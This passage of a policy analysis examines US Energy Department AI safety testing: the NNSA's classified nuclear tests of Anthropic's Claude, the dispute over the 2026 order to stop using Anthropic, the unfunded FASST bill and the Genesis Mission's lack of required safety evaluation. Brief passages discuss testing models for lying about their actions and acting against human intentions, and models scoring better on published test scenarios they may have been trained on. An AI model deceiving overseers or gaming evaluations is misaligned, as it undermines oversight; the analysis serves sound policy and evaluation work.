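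Khlaaf is right that a model can't repeat a document it has never seen. But the government is also concerned that a model might gather scattered public facts, correct the errors in them and explain the result to someone who could not have done this alone. Whether Claude can do this to a dangerous degree is a factual question, and the NNSA's tests presumably provide evidence about it. Because the results are secret, Khlaaf can't see them, and Anthropic, which has seen only a summary, can't use them to answer her in public. The tests therefore haven't resolved their disagreement.

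### The order to stop using Claude

The partnership was voluntary, and a separate dispute soon put it in doubt. PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported that the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude and wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that act without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

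An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Agencies had six months to phase the technology out. Taken literally, that wording covered the testing partnership as well as ordinary use of Claude, which was extensive. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers.

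A government that distrusts an AI company may not want to use its models, but it has more reason to test them for danger. The public can keep using Claude whatever federal agencies do, so if the NNSA stopped testing it, officials would know less about a model still in wide use. Anthropic could not easily have done this testing itself, since it was running no nuclear evaluations of its own in 2025. A law like S. 4664 would have preserved the Energy Department's duty to evaluate AI risks, but Anthropic could still have withdrawn, or the president could have told the department to stop buying from it.

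### What secrecy costs

Both parties to a secret test have reasons to describe it favourably. Anthropic's announcement of the partnership helped its reputation whether or not the results were good. The company also wanted government customers. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) says the NNSA work was meant to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top-secret environments, which would help the company sell it there as well as protect the public. The NNSA needed the company's cooperation to continue. Outsiders have to trust both parties' accounts, though none of this is evidence that either misled anyone.

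Secrecy also prevents customers and legislators from knowing whether one developer's model gives away more sensitive information than another's, so a careless developer feels little pressure to improve. The laboratories themselves warned in 2023 that a certificate without a sound basis is worse than no certificate, and the public can't judge whether the basis is sound if it is classified.

Khlaaf has made a similar complaint about secrecy inside companies. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she objects that Anthropic withheld a model in the name of safety without giving false-positive rates or a comparison with existing security tools. She says withholding it "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". Another expert quoted there, Ajder, thought the company's claims were substantial. The case involved no classified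 information. A company can shut out independent experts without the government's help, and opening up the department's tests would not have changed that.

Independent reviewers could still examine tests that are kept from the public. A second weapons laboratory could repeat a sample of the tests, or Congress could send cleared staff to examine them. The reviewers could publish a short statement on whether the tests were well designed and whether the summary given to the company was fair. This would be much better than relying on the testing laboratory and the company alone, though much weaker than open publication.

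### Sorting the bill's risks

The case for classified testing is very strong for two of the nine risks in the committee's version of the bill. One is that a model helps generate nuclear weapons information. The other is that it generates information at a given classification level, which nobody can assess without knowing what is classified. For both, open testing by outsiders can show that a model readily answers questions about a forbidden subject, but not whether the answers are correct.

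The need for classified facilities varies within the broad entry on chemical, biological, radiological and other threats. Radiological questions may come close to nuclear secrets, but much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is in the scientific literature, and the danger comes from collecting it and making it easy to follow. Testers need to control the questions and answers, as Hanke and colleagues at Johns Hopkins recommended, but most testers don't need access to state secrets. Anthropic's biology trial used outside contractors, and the company published the scores. A classified facility is necessary here only when the test draws on intelligence, such as what a foreign weapons program has found difficult.

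For malware, researchers can likewise test a model against practice networks and publish the results, but tests based on a foreign intelligence service's techniques, or on weaknesses in a real power grid, have to remain secret. Whether studying data compromise requires a classified facility depends on the data. Anyone can study whether an open model leaks its training data, but if a model was trained on weapons data, the department could study its leaks only inside a classified facility.

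Secrecy is much less useful in testing for deception and for autonomous action against human intentions. A security clearance does not help a tester recognise that a model lied about what it had done. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such behaviour, so they need to see one another's evidence, and companies can publish much of it. The Anthropic system card with no nuclear results contains a detailed assessment of the models' alignment, which is 29 pages long according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A developer's report on its own model is not an independent check, but outside researchers can try to reproduce what it describes.

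Some tests do need classified facilities. If an agency connects a model to secret intelligence systems, it should test for deception there too, because the model may behave differently with those tools and documents. Testers also have good reason to keep some scenarios private, since a developer might train a future model on them, but a university can do that without a classified facility.

Secrecy could worsen one of the risks on the bill's list, the one concerning public trust, because a government that tests AI in secret gives people little reason to believe its reassurances. The list omits ordinary unreliability, although the clause on safety research covers it. Measuring how often a grid model is wrong requires good data, some of which may be confidential, and a fair test, but the methods for calculating an error rate are not secret. The last entry on the list is for unforeseen risks,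 and no one can tell in advance whether testing for those will need classified facilities.

The department needed classified facilities for a small but serious part of the work, and using them for the rest might have done harm. It could have started each project in the open and moved only the sensitive questions, answers or data onto a secure network. Starting in secret is easier for a weapons agency, because officials may face punishment for releasing a secret but usually don't for classifying too much.

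### What would settle the argument

The NNSA could run a very useful experiment by collecting a few hundred answers about nuclear weapons from several models and having two groups grade them separately. One group would be its own weapons scientists, and the other would be physicists who have never worked with classified material and would rely on the open literature. The second group would need close supervision, and its grades might have to stay secret along with the answers, but the department could probably publish how often the groups agreed.

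If open experts and weapons scientists almost always agreed, the open experts could do most of the testing and the NNSA could handle only the doubtful cases. If the open experts repeatedly passed answers that alarmed the weapons scientists, the case for classified testing would be about as strong as its supporters believe. Supporters and critics of classified testing currently rely on argument. It is very plausible that weapons scientists would notice things others miss, but nobody outside the government knows how often this changes the assessment of a model.

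Each year, the department could also publish how many models it tested, how many of those it tested before release, and how many developers changed something because of the results. Publishing these numbers would help show whether classified testing is worth its cost and would not identify a dangerous model. Long delays, or years of tests that led to no changes, would be evidence against the present arrangement.

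For deception and other behavioural failures, researchers could run a different comparison, testing the same models on published scenarios and on similar ones kept private. If the models did much better on the published scenarios, developers had probably trained them on those scenarios, deliberately or not, and testers would need to keep more of their material private. The bill's data platforms would have suited both experiments because they had open and classified parts, but the bill would not have required the Secretary to run either.

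## Whether money would have reached the safety work

Having two groups of physicists grade a few hundred answers would cost far less than a supercomputer, but the Energy Department would still have needed money for it and for the much larger program of safety research and testing in the Senate bill. The bill's July 2024 text authorized $12 billion for FASST but reserved none of it for safety. The committee's November version specified no amount for FASST.

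Neither version became law, so nobody can check where the money would have gone. But the amounts in the bill and that year's budget papers give a fairly good idea of the risk that the safety work would have gone unfunded.

### The July text's $12 billion

The July text of the U.S. Senate bill authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years. This covered all of section 4, which contains nearly everything in the bill about FASST: datasets, supercomputers, models, research centres, training and the AI risk program. The annual amount was more than twice the 2024 budget of the program that houses most of the department's computing research, which the Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update* puts at $1.02 billion.

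Only two uses had a guaranteed minimum. The Secretary had to set up at least eight research centres and give each at least $30 million a year, or $240 million in total. At least 10 percent of the money had to go to educating and training AI workers, which at full funding is another $240 million. That leaves $1.92 billion a year, or 80 percent, for the Secretary to divide, with no minimum for the safety research clauses or the AI risk program.

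Any figure for what FASST would have spent on AI safety is a guess, because the bill would have let a Secretary spend a billion dollars a year on testing and alignment research, or only a few million. Some of the reserved money might also have gone to safety, since a centre could have specialised in evaluation and a training grant could have produced red-teamers.

The minimums would have mattered more if Congress had appropriated much less than it authorized, as it often does. Both minimums applied to the money appropriated. The training share would have shrunk with the total, but the $30 million per centre would not have. The table below applies the July rules to the full authorization, to the president's request for fiscal year 2025, and to the amounts that Senate appropriators recommended for AI that summer. Nobody proposed the smaller sums under this bill, so the calculation is only an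 illustration.

| Annual money for FASST | Eight centres | Training (10 percent) | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.4 billion (July authorization) | $240 million | $240 million | $1.92 billion |
| $455 million (president's request) | $240 million | $45.5 million | $169.5 million |
| $260 million (Senate appropriators' two AI sums, if separate) | $240 million | $26 million | Nothing; $6 million short |
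| $100 million (their new AI line alone) | $240 million | $10 million | Nothing; $150 million short |

If total funding had been below about $267 million, the centres and the training would have used all of it. The Secretary could have freed a little money by counting training at the centres towards the 10 percent reserved for training. But the sponsors had protected the centres and the training from cuts, so any cuts would have fallen on everything else, including safety research and the AI risk program.

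### How the sums disappeared

The committee substitute removed the $2.4 billion authorization, the minimum funding for each centre and the 10 percent for training, and specified no sums in their place. It still required the Secretary to set up at least eight centres and to hire and train at least 500 new researchers.

The only authorization of appropriations left in the U.S. Senate bill was for screening foreign visitors to the laboratories. It authorized "such sums as may be necessary" for each fiscal year from 2024 to 2032, although fiscal year 2024 had ended seven weeks before the committee approved the text. The screening section also has its own definitions, some of which repeat terms that the bill had already defined. The outdated year and the repeated terms suggest that the drafters copied the section from an earlier text written for another purpose.

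The transcript of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' September hearing provides some support for this. Manchin said he and Barrasso had been working on research security with colleagues on the Intelligence Committee, and that he expected to get it done in that year's defence authorization bill. If the visitor section came from that work, its funding clause isn't evidence that the committee cared more about visitors than about AI.

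Neither sponsor appears to have explained why the FASST money was dropped, and neither their amendment nor any committee report gives a reason. All three provisions were already missing from the U.S. Senate amendment that Manchin and Murkowski offered, so the two senators made the decision or at least accepted it, and no opponent had to remove the provisions at the committee meeting.

The bill most likely had no dollar amount for political reasons. The committee approved it by voice vote along with dozens of others, which works only if nobody objects strongly, and a $12 billion price would have given members worried about spending a reason to object. A bill without a price is also easier to attach to a larger one in the last weeks of a Congress.

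The funding promised to the research centres may also have been a problem. The centres were to receive their minimum for five to seven years, but the bill authorized money for only five. In its *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024), the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the department made awards that depended on future years' appropriations. Sponsors who needed the appropriators' goodwill had reason to avoid adding eight more, but this is a guess.

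Congress can appropriate money for an agency's duty even when the law creating that duty names no amount, so it could still have funded FASST after the sponsors removed the sum. Removing it eliminated a ceiling as well as a target. But FASST's supporters would have had no figure in the statute to cite when they asked appropriators for money.

Removing the minimums might have helped the safety work a little, because the centres and the training would no longer have had first claim on a small budget. A Secretary with $100 million could have paid for a modest testing program and started the centres slowly, or could have put the whole sum into the centres, which the bill still required.

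Some later summaries still give the July figures. AGORA's database entry marks the bill as defunct but says that it "allocates $2.4 billion annually for five years". That amount matches the July text, which only authorized the money. BABL AI's *U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance AI Research and Innovation* is less accurate. In a March 2026 update, the company describes the bill as still moving through Congress and still requiring 10 percent for training, but the bill had died more than a year earlier, and the committee had dropped the training requirement before that.

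The official copy of the reported bill prints the whole July version first, struck through, and then the replacement. A reader who searches it for the authorization of appropriations finds the deleted $2.4 billion first and can easily mistake it for part of the current text.

### What appropriators offered

Any actual funding for FASST would have come from Congress's annual spending bills, mainly the one for energy and water. President Biden sent Congress his fiscal year 2025 budget in March 2024, two months before Turk announced FASST. The $455 million it requested was less than a fifth of the annual sum in the July bill.

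Senate appropriators unanimously approved their version of the spending bill on 1 August. According to CRA, they recommended a new $100 million line for AI and machine learning and expressed support for FASST. They also wanted the Office of Science to spend at least $160 million on AI. It is unclear from CRA's account whether the $100 million was part of the $160 million. Even if the two were separate, together they were far less than the president's $455 million figure, which may have covered more offices.

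The appropriators were not short of money overall. Their full bill, which also covered dams, harbours and nuclear weapons, was about $5.2 billion above the president's request, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The committee's overview of priorities for the Energy Department mentions scientific computing, nonproliferation, the weapons stockpile and the cleanup of nuclear sites, but not AI.

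CRA describes the AI money as funding for research. Appropriators encouraged the department to apply AI to the Office of Science's mission "with a focus on accelerating scientific discovery". CRA does not mention safety, evaluation or red-teaming, but it represents computing researchers and reports what interests them, so the omission is weak evidence of what senators thought of safety work. Still, CRA's account suggests that discovery was the easiest part of FASST to win support for.

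What the money could be used for also depended on which office received it. The Senate Appropriations Committee funds the NNSA from the defence side of the budget and the Office of Science from the civilian side. More AI money for the Office of Science could have paid for work on error bars or alignment at Argonne or Oak Ridge, but not normally for the NNSA's weapons experts to test chatbots.

House appropriators recommended $8.39 billion for the Office of Science, compared with $8.60 billion in the Senate bill. But the two chambers were only $40 million apart on the office's computing program, according to CRA, and both wanted to raise its budget by at least $90 million.

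Congress kept the government open with temporary funding measures through the winter. In March 2025 it passed a continuing resolution for the rest of the fiscal year, which held nearly all accounts at their 2024 levels. For the Office of Science, that level was $360 million below what Senate appropriators had recommended, and the new AI budget line they had proposed was never created.

Under a continuing resolution, agencies can generally carry on with existing work but may not start anything new. This was a bigger problem for FASST than for model testing, which the NNSA had already begun. According to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources transcript of the September hearing, Fu told senators that the NNSA had taken up the issue before President Biden signed his executive order, and that the department was working on an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. She gave no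 figure in that answer for what the testing cost, but the department was evidently paying for it from money it already had.

### The end of S. 4664

The bill had lapsed by the time Congress settled the budget. It went on the Senate calendar on 21 November 2024, which made it eligible for debate but didn't schedule a debate. LegiList shows no action after that date. The bill expired with the 118th Congress on 3 January 2025, and its lead sponsor, Manchin, retired from the Senate the same day.

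Passing the bill in those last weeks would not have solved the money problem. If it had become law at the start of January 2025, the Secretary would have had until early July to establish FASST and three years, until January 2028, to carry out the safety duties. Unless Congress had made an exception, the department would have been on a 2024 budget until the end of September 2025, so the Secretary would have had to take money from existing programs or lose about nine months of the three years.

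### Flexibility or competition

The lack of minimum funding for safety may just reflect ordinary drafting for a program with many parts. The July text set no minimums for datasets, supercomputers, foundation models or applications either. Nobody in 2024 knew what good AI testing would cost, and a figure that Congress fixed for five years could soon have been wrong.

Safety work is also hard to separate from the rest of the budget. If checking large models took as much computing power as the laboratories had warned in 2023, much of the safety budget would have paid for time on the same machines everyone else was using. It would also be hard to decide whether adding error bars to a grid model counts as safety research or as part of finishing the model.

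Safety research might have had to compete with computing for money, and might have lost. A supercomputer contract commits a department to large payments over several years, and a partly built supercomputer is of little use, but a study of deception in language models can be delayed a year without anyone outside the laboratory noticing. The bill gave the Secretary no reason to treat the study as urgent, since it set the same three-year deadline for building models as for studying their risks.

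Safety work would also have competed for money with other parts of FASST. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told the September hearing that getting data ready for AI was a "huge part of FASST" and the most important part of the work. In her spoken opening statement, Fu said FASST would deliver data, computing, scientific models and their applications. She discussed AI safety only when Senator John Hickenlooper asked about it, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources transcript.

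Testing depends more on scarce experts than on machines, and Gleason said that Oak Ridge lost many people to industry. The July bill's training money would eventually have produced more graduates, but it would have done little to keep experienced weapons scientists who can tell whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous. To keep them, the Secretary would have needed to use some of the money not set aside for a specific use.

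Safety work would more likely have had to compete with the rest of FASST for money, though that doesn't mean the sponsors wanted it to lose. A budget of $2.4 billion a year would probably have left enough for a serious testing program, because testing AI systems costs much less than building them. But appropriators were discussing a few hundred million dollars or less, and on that budget, safety funding would have depended heavily on whether the Secretary personally cared about it.

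### What a minimum for safety would have changed

If the July bill had reserved 5 percent for safety, the share would have been $120 million a year at full funding, about $23 million under the president's request, and $5 million under a $100 million appropriation. If a laboratory scientist costs about half a million dollars a year with overheads, $5 million would pay for ten people. They could test a few models a year for nuclear knowledge, but could not train large models to study how dangerous behaviour develops.

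The wording of a minimum would have mattered as much as the percentage. A minimum for the whole safety pillar would have had almost no effect, because the pillar included developing foundation models and the Secretary could have met the requirement by building one. The minimum would have had to name the clause on risk and alignment research and the AI risk program to do any good. Even then, the department could have relabelled some of its existing cybersecurity research to meet it, particularly after the substitute added cybersecurity to that clause. A 5 percent minimum would not have helped in fiscal year 2025, because FASST had no funding that year.

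A separate line for AI testing in the annual spending bill would have protected the money better, because the Secretary would have needed approval to spend it on computers instead. Under the rules in the Senate Appropriations Committee report, moving money from one activity to another counts as a "reprogramming". The Secretary has to justify a reprogramming in detail and get approval from the appropriations committees of both chambers before committing the money.

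The same rules cover any significant departure from a program that the department described in its budget request. The department could therefore have given its testers some protection, even without S. 4664, by clearly describing their work in the request and specifying a dollar amount for it.

None of this would work unless someone checked how the department spent the money. In the same report, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the department was still not submitting a five-year spending plan that Congress had required in its fiscal year 2012 spending law. S. 4664 would have required a similar five-year projection of spending on each critical and emerging technology, including test beds.

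The bill's annual report would probably have been more useful, because it had to cover spending under each program. The AI risk program was a separate program, so Congress would have learned what it cost, though only after the Secretary had spent the money. But the report could have counted the safety research inside FASST only as part of a larger total. If spending on the risk program had been close to zero, appropriators could have given it its own line item the following year.

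## What became of the safety elements in the Genesis Mission

FASST ended before appropriators had given its testers a budget line. When S. 4664 expired on 3 January 2025, the proposal still had an office to promote it, and the department was still testing AI models under Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order later in the month. The department reorganised the office in November 2025, and four days later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science program that resembles FASST in most respects. The biggest difference is that its founding texts don't require anyone to test models for danger, although parts of the department still run such tests.

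### The end of FASST

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the day he took office, along with dozens of President Biden's other orders, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *Week of Jan 20, 2025* (2025). The deadline for the department's plan on evaluation tools and testbeds had passed in July 2024, so the revocation mainly ended the department's duty to carry out the plan. It didn't forbid testing, so officials could continue, but they could also stop without needing a reason.

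FASST had no law or order of its own to repeal, and the department doesn't appear to have announced its end. McKenzie (2025), in *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization*, reports that Fu's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies became the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps in a reorganisation on 20 November 2025. FedScoop noted that the old office was missing from the new organisation chart and that a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum might have some of its functions.

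These accounts are compatible. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes the AI and quantum office as leading the department's work on advanced supercomputers and AI, which made up most of FASST. The other office's new name suggests that it kept some planning work. Both offices report to Darío Gil, the department's Under Secretary for Science, who now directs the Genesis Mission.

The reorganisation may have had little effect on the testing of commercial models. Holland & Knight found no significant change at the NNSA, which had been doing the testing.

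### Money for self-improving models

Congress first paid for something like FASST in a budget law, Public Law 119-21, which took effect on 4 July 2025. Section 50404 appropriates $150 million, available until 30 September 2026. The Secretary of Energy must have the national laboratories work with industry to prepare the department's scientific data for AI, and must also "initiate seed efforts for self-improving artificial intelligence models for science and engineering". Scientists are to get the models through an "American science cloud", a system of public and private cloud computing.

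The section doesn't require anyone to evaluate or red-team these models, or to study whether they are trustworthy. Its closest provision is the definition of the science cloud, which requires the cloud to comply with applicable legal, regulatory and privacy standards. By contrast, the final version of S. 4664 listed nine risks from AI but specified no money for FASST.

The law also doesn't define "self-improving". It could mean a model that proposes an experiment, learns from the result and proposes a better one, a fairly ordinary aim for an automated laboratory. It could also mean a system that redesigns its own software or training, which worries many AI safety researchers because people might lose track of how it has changed. In both cases, a test of today's version is weaker evidence about next month's, so a program to build such models needs repeated testing more than one that trains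 a model once and releases it.

The Department of Energy asked for advice on section 50404 in its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), which it signed on 21 November and published on 5 December. The notice describes a planned consortium of public and private bodies. The department asked how to structure partnerships, prepare data, develop self-improving models and deliver them to scientists. Unlike the FASST request, the notice has no questions on red-teaming or the risks of open release. The department said it intended to post the non-confidential responses, which it had not promised to do for FASST.

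### What the Genesis order requires

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed the order that created the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the effort with the Manhattan Project, as Turk and Stevens did in 2023 when arguing for an AI program. The order directs the Energy Secretary to build a platform that combines supercomputers, scientific datasets, foundation models, robotic laboratories and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

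The order contains many security provisions. The platform must meet federal requirements on classified information, cybersecurity and supply chains. Outside partners must follow strict rules on data access, privacy and export controls. The Secretary must also establish procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of anyone who wants to use the platform.

Most of these duties protect the platform from thieves, spies and careless partners. Vetting also gives some protection against misuse. The Center for AI Policy had recommended identity checks based on a model's risk, and the Genesis order requires vetting for all users. But background checks can't reveal that a model's confident answer about a reactor is wrong, or that an agent has started to pursue a goal its user didn't set.

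The order doesn't require anyone to evaluate models for dangerous abilities, red-team them or research trustworthiness. It uses the word "evaluate" for AI agents that evaluate the results of experiments. Section 6, "Evaluation and Reporting", covers the program's progress. Each year the Secretary must report to the president on the platform's status, its users, research results, partnerships and any needs. The Secretary could mention a dangerous model in that report but doesn't have to, and the order doesn't require sending a copy to Congress.

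One clause of the Genesis Mission order might have led to some safety work. It gave the Secretary 240 days to review robotic laboratories in which AI directs the experiments, including the "technical and operational standards needed". Those standards could include rules for when a robot must stop and wait for a person, but the order doesn't mention accidents, so they could equally be limited to file formats and equipment.

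The Institute for Law & AI called the order a timely opportunity to modernise oversight of "potential dual-use concerns" as AI and automated laboratories speed up research. It cited biotechnology as one field where these concerns are routine. On this reading, other policies still had to provide this oversight.

Leaving out safety and assurance can reasonably be defended, since an order to build a research platform doesn't have to cover every subject, and the 2021 law on the department's AI research already lets the Secretary fund work on reliability. Still, FASST's planners had put "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in the title of the pillar on models, one of the proposal's four. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, a set of Department of Energy slides from March 2026, lists the new program's pillars as "infrastructure, data, models, and partnerships", without that phrase.

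### Challenges and awards

The Genesis Mission organises its research around national challenges, 26 of which the Department of Energy announced on 12 February 2026. *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) presents them as building on the Genesis order and on Trump's earlier order about removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

None of the challenge titles in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* is about the safety, evaluation or trustworthiness of AI. Two include "safer" or "safety", but one refers to nuclear power and the other to the nuclear weapons enterprise. Another three are about assessing nuclear threats, keeping nuclear materials from spreading, and tracing nuclear and radiological material to its source. These three challenges would use AI against other dangers, much as the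 "counter-adversarial" clause in S. 4664 would have.

The count of zero slightly understates the assurance work, because some of the descriptions include it. The nuclear energy challenge calls for "explainable AI solutions" and for people to stay involved in the workflow. The fusion challenge would use simulations to study how a plant might fail and how much margin its design has. The laboratories asked for this kind of engineering caution in their 2023 report. But this work is part of individual applications, and the titles don't indicate a separate effort to find methods that work for AI in general.

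For its biotechnology challenge, the department wants AI that can help with "designing biology on demand" and guide autonomous experiments. The description lists biosecurity among the fields that would benefit but doesn't mention that the same system might help someone design a pathogen. Hanke and colleagues had sent the department a detailed letter about this risk a little over a year earlier.

In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for research on the challenges. It announced the first selections on 22 July (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). Of the 278 awards, universities led 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. The largest was a three-year, $60 million project to build and run nuclear facilities faster, more safely and at lower cost. FedScoop's *Energy Department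 demos Genesis Mission platform* put the total at $250 million and reported that most awards were for small, first-phase teams.

The Department of Energy announced more awards on 8 October. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger second-phase projects worth $159 million and mentions six more small ones. The department gave the total for the first year as 297 projects, one more than the two announcements add up to. The funding figures of $250 million and $159 million add up to $409 million, far more than the original $293 million. The department may have added money, or the figures may cover different periods.

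At least nine of the 12 second-phase projects are about something other than assurance, according to the department's descriptions. They cover a fusion device, RNA structures, particle physics, geothermal reservoirs, rare-earth elements, enzymes, rugged microchips, particle accelerators and error correction in quantum computers. The other awards can't be counted this way because the July announcement gives totals and broad subjects without naming individual projects.

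FASST's supporters had wanted both projects devoted to AI safety and safety work done as part of other research. A full list of project titles would reveal only the first kind. A team that builds a computer model of a reactor, for example, may spend half its time checking the model's errors and never use the word "assurance".

### Gil's account after one year

Gil gave two interviews for the mission's first anniversary. In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, he said that "a lot got done" but that money was limiting the results. About 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. Companies had committed $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help, and the mission's consortium had grown from about 40 organisations in July to around 70. Gil said that preparing datasets and upgrading scientific instruments were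 still unfinished. The article doesn't mention testing models for danger.

The White House requested $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices, almost the same as the $455 million that Biden's budget had requested for FASST. At the time of the interview, Congress had not passed either chamber's version, and the department was running on 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

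According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil also rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2025) shows that the administration had already proposed cutting the Office of Science by 14 percent for fiscal year 2026, though both chambers' bills would have given it much more. If Genesis does compete with the rest of the science budget, a study of AI reliability that isn't part of any Genesis challenge would be easy to postpone.

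Under FASST, the Energy Department would have had to persuade companies to hand over their models for testing. Genesis offers researchers a choice of commercial models through its own platform, so the department could require a safety test before including a model. That would give it some leverage over companies without a new law. The department hasn't said publicly whether it tests models for dangerous abilities before adding them.

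### Two kinds of red-teaming

The Genesis Mission includes red-teaming, but for a different purpose than FASST's. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, from February 2026, Gil said the program had had "a red-team, blue-team element" from the first day. "We're going to use the most powerful AI network to attack ourselves," he said. One team uses AI to attack the platform while another defends it, and both learn from the result.

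This is a test of the platform's defences. If attackers get in through a weak login system, engineers repair it. FASST's red-teaming and the testing under Executive Order 14110 were about what a model might help people to do. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent, its developer has to add safeguards, retrain the model or keep it from some users.

A system can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a platform could keep out hackers while one of its models gives a vetted biologist unsafe instructions, or a chatbot could refuse every dangerous request while running on a poorly secured server.

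The tests do overlap in cybersecurity. An AI system that breaks into the Genesis platform can break into a well-defended network, which is useful to know about any model that the public can buy. The attacking team could record which models succeeded, how much human help they needed and which safeguards they ignored. Gil described the exercises only as a way to improve the defences, so it is unclear whether anyone keeps such a record or sends it to the developers.

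The department showed an audience in Washington a recorded video of the platform on 22 July. Researchers sign in once, choose a commercial model and connect it to the laboratories' data and simulation tools. They can also add their own tools. In the video, the department promised "No waiting on procurement", FedScoop reported.

Quick access will please scientists, but it also creates many combinations of models, data and tools, the kind of problem Hanke and colleagues had warned about. A company testing its model before release can't test it with a laboratory's private dataset or with an agent that a user writes later, so only the department can test the whole combination.

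Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a talk in which Gil acknowledged concern about the risks of scaling AI systems rapidly. He thought that progress in fusion or quantum computing would persuade critics. That may work for people who doubt that AI is useful, but a fusion breakthrough might further worry those who fear that AI will become too capable.

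### What is behind the old FASST address

FASST's most visible remnant is its web address, energy.gov/fasst. In November 2024 it led to the department's FASST page, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *DOE FASST Initiative RFI* (Hanke et al., 2024) cites in its footnotes. On 20 November 2026 it led to a page titled "What is Super Intelligence?", whose "Responsible SI" section lists adversarial testing for CBRN threats and cyber threats to the grid, AI testbeds, privacy-enhancing technologies, and model assessment.

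The U.S. Department of Energy uses "Super Intelligence" for any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, including a simple program that forecasts electricity demand. AI researchers normally use the term for systems far more capable than people.

The department adopted this vocabulary in the autumn of 2026. On 18 September its main Genesis page, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), still included a promise to "harness AI", and by 8 October the department was announcing awards for Super Intelligence. Someone has therefore edited the page at the old FASST address recently, but perhaps not thoroughly. The text under "AI testbeds" refers to "SI testbeds", as if an editor had replaced the term there and missed the label. The page also repeats Turk's 2023 claim that the department's early investments helped to create components of today's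 AI chips. Much of the text may be older than the new vocabulary, so it is weak evidence that all the work it describes continues.

The list's mention of CBRN testing could refer to several efforts. The NNSA had a partnership with Anthropic, which Trump's February 2026 order put in doubt. In November 2024, the department and ten of its laboratories joined the TRAINS Taskforce under the US AI Safety Institute. The department described the taskforce's purpose as coordinated testing of advanced models in areas including nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber security. It is unclear from public sources whether the taskforce still meets or how many models it has tested.

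Another page, the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*, was still online in October 2025. On it, the department described AI testbeds at seven laboratories and said that its teams worked with other agencies to red-team models on testbeds for risks including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Some of the systems can hold classified data. The department also said it would work with the US AI Safety Institute on privacy-enhancing technologies, so at least part of the page probably dates from the Biden administration. The page includes no budget or results for the red-teaming.

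The evidence is much better for the power grid. In April 2026 the department's cybersecurity office, CESER, and Lawrence Livermore opened a testbed called Mjölnir, which the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) calls an "AI model assurance platform". An electric utility or technology company can upload an AI model it uses for planning or running the grid, and the platform runs various attacks on it. The results show how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how readily it leaks private data, and how well it works when something else fails. A utility can then compare several models before buying one.

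CESER followed this in July with Stormbreaker, which tests language models and AI agents in power systems and in the computers that control industrial equipment. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. In "configuration transfer", testers change one part of the setup at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect. In "limit discovery", they make a task harder until the model fails.

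Stormbreaker is closer to FASST's idea of evaluation than anything in the Genesis order. Its users can study how well a model helps defend a power system and how well it might help someone attack one. Its first method also deals with the problem of combinations, because testers can swap one set of tools for another. A biological version would be very useful, though it would need much stricter control over who could use it.

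Participation in both testbeds is voluntary, and CESER hasn't said that a bad result would stop anyone from using a model. Mjölnir tests models that people choose to upload, so a vendor can decline to submit a weak one. CESER also hasn't published results showing whether the tests have changed utilities' plans.

Model assessment is the vaguest item on the list. The department says it is assessing the "scientific capabilities" of models and studying their "thresholds and performance". That could mean finding which model is best at chemistry, which is not a safety test, or finding the point at which a model's skill in chemistry becomes dangerous. The department doesn't explain which it means or name a program that does the work.

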